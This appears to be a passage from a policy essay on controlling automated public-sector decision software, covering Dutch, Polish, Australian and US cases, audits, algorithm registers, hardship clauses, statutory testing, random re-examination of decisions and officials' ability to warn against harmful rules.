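Those checks supplied facts that the software did not have, as well as approving a result. A person can also listen to someone whose circumstances fit none of the categories, as Ada's work coach did by phoning her. Green's evidence that people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes is a weaker objection to having them gather facts and listen than to having them sign off on a final decision.

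Agencies could therefore have reviewers check fewer cases more thoroughly. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff hours for 10,000 automated decisions. If officials have to approve every decision, they get six minutes for each. If 500 people object, the agency could instead spend 800 hours on their cases, or 96 minutes on each. The other 200 hours would allow equally thorough checks of 125 randomly chosen cases in which nobody objected. These checks would help the agency find faults that affect people who don't know they can complain or are afraid to.

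This arrangement would be wrong for decisions that do serious harm before anyone can object, such as detention or stopping a family's only income. For those decisions, a person should examine the case first and have enough time to do it properly. For other decisions, an agency in the EU would have to give up the legal advantage of a routine signature. It would need a law that permits the automated decision and would have to explain the software's logic to the people affected.

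## Controlling those who write the rules

If officials review fewer decisions individually, more depends on the software's rules being right. Bovens and Zouridis regarded writing those rules as a form of legislation and wanted designers to be publicly accountable for it. Courts provide some control. For example, an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules that designers had built into the Dutch student finance system. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, so in 2002 Bovens and Zouridis proposed several controls that do not depend on a lawsuit.

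### Supervision by parliament and auditors

Under one proposal, an agency would show parliament in advance what automating a new law involved and which policy choices the law left open, so that members could make those choices themselves. In Poland, parliament could have learned from such a review that officials planned to put 60 percent of unemployed people in the middle profile. Agencies would also describe their decision software and its links to other systems in their annual reports. Few members of parliament know much about software, so Bovens and Zouridis suggested that the national audit office or a separate supervisor examine it for them.

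The Netherlands has since tried this kind of audit. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 public organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. For more than half of these systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, which is also a weakness of Canada's impact questionnaire.

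A later audit examined iTrechter, a profiling tool used by the Dutch police. The same audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, describes the results in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), its answers to questions from parliament's digital affairs committee. The police had objective grounds for the characteristics in the profiles, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination, but had done nothing to prevent indirect discrimination. They had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, and for about half of the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified the personal data they used.

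Members of parliament would have struggled to discover this on their own. But the auditors had not investigated many of the other matters the committee asked about. When members asked how to get a better view of the justice ministry's IT security, the auditors replied that it was up to parliament to question the minister about progress. An audit office can find a fault, but it needs politicians to keep asking about it until the agency corrects it.

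According to a debate record published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, one party suggested sending new high-impact algorithms that process personal data to parliament in advance, as happens with some legislation. Members could then debate them if necessary. They could not debate every system, so someone would have to decide which were important enough, and agencies would have another reason to describe theirs as minor.

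### Publishing the decision rules

Bovens and Zouridis also wanted agencies to put their forms, checklists and decision trees online, so that people could work through their own case and compare the result. Marta, the invented Polish claimant, could then have discovered that a single point had put her in profile III.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, launched in 2022, gives some information about the systems that public bodies use. According to one entry, the health inspectorate uses a decision tree to help decide which new care providers to look at first. The entry also mentions a data protection assessment. A provider can learn from such a short description that software is involved, but not what result to expect.

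The register filled slowly. Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for government transparency, estimated that after two years it contained only 2 percent of the government algorithms with a significant impact. Parliament complained about the pace and asked whether registration should become a legal duty. The Dutch government (2025) reported that the register had grown from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,000 by September. By spring 2026 it had 1,424. This is progress, but these counts don't show how many systems are still missing.

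There is less evidence that the register helps anyone. In 2023 its own team, Algoritmeregister, identified nine groups of possible users, including citizens, journalists and supervisors, and interviewed 50 people about what would be useful to them. Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, studied a consortium of 13 Dutch public organisations that worked on a common standard for such registers. The consortium never decided who the register was for, and some civil servants expected it to cause needless fuss. Nouws describes a register as a way to inform people, who still need some way to act on the information. The consortium also wrote instructions to help staff who handle objections find out what an algorithm had done, but Nouws found no mention of these in later policy documents.

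Poland's labour ministry kept its formula secret because it feared people would manipulate their answers. That is a weak argument for hiding the rules on who qualifies for help, since people need to know them to claim what they are entitled to. The argument is stronger for risk selection, where someone who knew the indicators could avoid them. An agency could publish its eligibility rules in full and show its selection rules only to an outside auditor.

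### What makes a hardship clause work

Bovens and Zouridis saw hardship clauses as a way to make exceptions for facts the software has no field for. The Dutch childcare benefits law lacked such a clause, but simply adding one might not have helped the parents much.

When software decides routine cases, no official sees the file, so a clause that only officials can invoke has no effect until somebody objects. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested a citizen's charter, in which the agency promises that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request. People would still need to know about the promise, and staff would need to recognise a request. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, mishandled a request for individual treatment as recently as 2025.

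The software also has to let officials make exceptions. Australia's 2022 amendment on benefit cancellations worked much like a hardship clause, but officials never used it because the software cancelled payments automatically. It should have held each cancellation until an official had decided.

The program must also accept the official's answer. The Dutch family who could not document €200 of their childcare costs had to repay €9,000. An official might decide that they should repay only €200, but could not enter this if the program offered only "entitled" and "not entitled". The corrected result then has to reach every agency that used the old one, or the family may still owe the debt at another agency after winning an exception.

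Finally, exceptions should lead to better rules. Suppose 300 families get relief in a year, 240 of them because they had paid most but not all of their share. Their situation is evidently common, so the rule needs to change. The designers can correct it if they chose it, but if it is in the statute, the minister has to ask parliament to change it. Either way, the agency should search its records for families in the same position who never asked for help. Otherwise, a hardship clause mainly helps people who are good at complaining, and a government can defend a harsh rule by pointing to the exceptions.

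A hardship clause also brings back some of the favouritism that automation was meant to remove. Officials could limit this by giving written reasons for each exception, and the agency could publish anonymised summaries so that others in the same position can ask for the same treatment.

### Bringing clients and politicians into the design

Bovens and Zouridis suggested that panels of clients regularly review the software and help refine it. A panel that included homeless people might have told the Polish designers that homelessness was missing from their list of obstacles to finding work.

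AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, based on research in eight European countries, reports that caseworkers and the people affected seldom take a direct part in designing these systems. It recommends requiring public agencies to include both groups. Poland did include caseworkers from a few employment offices, but staff elsewhere still found that the fixed answers often did not fit. A panel of representatives therefore also needs to see how the software treats realistic cases, and the agency should have to reply to its objections.

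Elected politicians are often absent too. In *Dismantling Digital Cages*, Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022) found that Dutch policy departments depended so heavily on technical staff that these staff took the lead in design. Most agencies could not develop the systems themselves and used outside suppliers.

Nouws's later work proposes a way to give more control to politicians, who would first write down the system's goals and limits in order of importance. A team of civil servants with different expertise would then map the whole system, including the software, the rules and the people who work with them, and offer several designs with the likely consequences of each. The politicians would make the final decision, and team members could add a written dissent. The agency could buy individual components but could not outsource the overall design.

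Nouws tried this out in a Dutch municipality with a few city councillors and civil servants, who had to design a way to pay an energy allowance to households that could no longer afford their bills. The councillors ranked humane treatment above getting the money to the right households, which the civil servants found strange. The civil servants considered paying people automatically, waiting for applications, or combining the two. They preferred the combination, the only option they had not mapped.

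Drawing the maps cleared up a misunderstanding. A policy specialist seemed to assume that staff would check every application by hand, until colleagues explained there would be too many. Councillors felt they had more influence than usual, but one still did not feel confident enough to choose a design. The civil servants trusted the objection procedure to catch mistakes but did not work out how it would operate.

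Only two councillors and two civil servants stayed to the end, no citizens took part, and nobody was going to build the system. The exercise is some evidence that mapping a whole system helps specialists understand each other, but it would take a real project to find out whether it leads to software that treats people better.

### Public notice before a software change

An agency can still alter a carefully designed system later without telling anyone, as US immigration authorities did when they removed the release recommendation from their detention software. American agencies must usually publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments, but rules about internal procedure are exempt. Talbert argues that some software changes should count as binding rules. The proposed test has three conditions:

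- Officials must use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
- Its design limits the lawful ways of reasoning about a case.
- That design shapes the official record that courts rely on.

For systems that meet the test, agencies would disclose which options the software makes available or blocks, the order of the steps and whatever shapes the record, but they would not have to publish the source code. They would also have to consider whether a major change requires public notice and comment.

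The detention software is a difficult case for this test. Officers could still order a release themselves, so the agency could argue that it had removed no lawful option, yet releases fell by about half. Talbert treats a significant effect on outcomes as a reason to consider public notice. This seems a better main criterion, because an agency can estimate the effect before making the change.

An agency can check how a new version of the system would change recommendations by running the old and new versions on the same past cases. Suppose 250 out of 10,000 people would receive a harsher recommendation under the new version and 150 a more lenient one. The total number of harsh recommendations might rise by only 100, but 400 people would get a different recommendation. The agency should publish both figures, broken down by group. Officials may not follow every recommendation, so the real effect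 could be smaller.

Talbert would exempt small threshold adjustments from consultation if they do not materially affect outcomes. The legislature should define "materially", because an agency that wants to avoid consultation will prefer a definition that exempts more changes.

Consultation also takes time, and an agency that finds an unlawful rule should not have to wait for comments before switching it off. It could make urgent corrections at once and notify the public afterwards.

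### Testing the code against the statute

Australia's employment department tested its benefit cancellation software only against its own outdated instructions. A better test would compare the software's results with what the statute requires. Lawyers outside the design team would invent cases and work out the lawful result of each, and the agency would run the cases through the software before launch and after every change in the law.

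One test case could have been a man who misses a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but comes in the same afternoon. After the 2022 amendment, an official had to consider whether cancelling his payment was appropriate. The software would have cancelled it automatically and failed the test.

This works best for rules with a definite answer. Where the law gives officials a choice, a test can check only that the software leaves the choice open. The lawyers may also misread the statute, as the Australian department did, so they should publish their test cases to let claimants' advisers dispute the expected results.

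### Re-examining a sample of decisions

Invented cases cannot reveal that an employer reported the wrong income or that a form left out something important. To find such errors, an independent body can draw a random sample of real decisions and decide them again from the beginning. If a fault affects a share *p* of all decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

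If a fault affects 1 percent of decisions, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including an affected case. If it affects 0.1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent, and the examiners would need about 3,000 cases to reach 95 percent.

Rare faults can still do serious harm. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, including 1,000 cancellations, and every cancellation is unlawful. A random sample of 300 decisions will probably include no cancellations, whereas a sample of 30 cancellations would reveal the problem. Examiners should therefore sample more heavily from the types of decision that hurt people most.

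Examiners also have to look beyond the agency's file. Under Robodebt, the file of a casual worker with a false debt could look complete even though it did not show when the person had earned the money. An examiner could have found out by phoning the employer.

AUTO-WELF recommends that each EU member state set up an Algorithm Ombudsman to protect people's rights and collect their experiences. It also recommends a European register, with a duty of documentation, that would cover simple systems outside the EU's AI Act. Covering them matters because fixed rules decide so many benefit and tax cases.

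But the proposal does not specify the new ombudsman's powers, and existing ombudsmen failed to stop either Robodebt or the Dutch recoveries of childcare benefits. The people who control decision software would need powers such as these:

| Task | Who could do it | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the goals and limits | Parliament or city council | See the options before the agency builds or buys the system, and reject them |
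| Test the code against the law | Lawyers outside the design team | Run cases through the live system, and delay a release that fails |
| Re-examine decisions | Audit office or ombudsman | Choose the cases, see internal advice, and contact citizens and employers |
| Correct similar cases | The agency, or a court if it refuses | Reopen decisions for people who never appealed |

### Officials who could refuse, delay or warn

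These controls are aimed at bad rules and wrong decisions. Frontline officials could also obstruct a government that wanted to do harm, because it needed them to carry out its policy.

A central claim in the argument about AI and the state in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is that states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people for taxes, labour, military service and voluntary compliance. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people may refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

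Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence in many areas at once. Governments will find AI attractive because it is cheaper and more consistent than officials and does not take bribes or object to policies on grounds of conscience. Services might even improve. Elections would continue, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation would lose less by ignoring them. Laws that require human oversight would probably only slow the change, because the incentive to get around them grows with their cost.

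This forecast goes well beyond casework. A state that calculates child benefit automatically still depends on people who work and pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But even simple software can remove the need for officials' cooperation, and Robodebt gives an idea of how much this matters. Staff working by hand at their earlier pace would have needed about 40 years to raise the scheme's 794,000 debts, giving a court or a new government far more time to stop it.

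Frontline officials do not reliably use their power to protect people. Boston's housing staff obstructed a lawful policy of racial integration, and American immigration officers resisted releasing people more than detaining them. Whether officials resist a harsh policy or a humane one depends on their own views, and the public can seldom see what they are doing. An elected government has good reason to want its lawful decisions carried out.

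Officials can still warn against a policy when it is automated, and warning is easier to defend than secret resistance. They warned about both Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries but failed to stop either policy. Someone who objects to an automated rule cannot even refuse to sign the next case, as an official who decides cases can.

Agencies could give staff a more open way to object. For example, a senior caseworker or lawyer who believed a rule was unlawful could be allowed to suspend it for a few days if they sent written reasons to the minister and an outside body such as the ombudsman. The outside body would then decide whether the suspension should continue until a court or parliament could consider the rule. Staff could still misuse this power to obstruct a policy they disliked, but they would have to do so under their own names. If payments depended on the suspended rule, the agency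 would have to keep making them in the meantime, or the suspension could leave families without an income.
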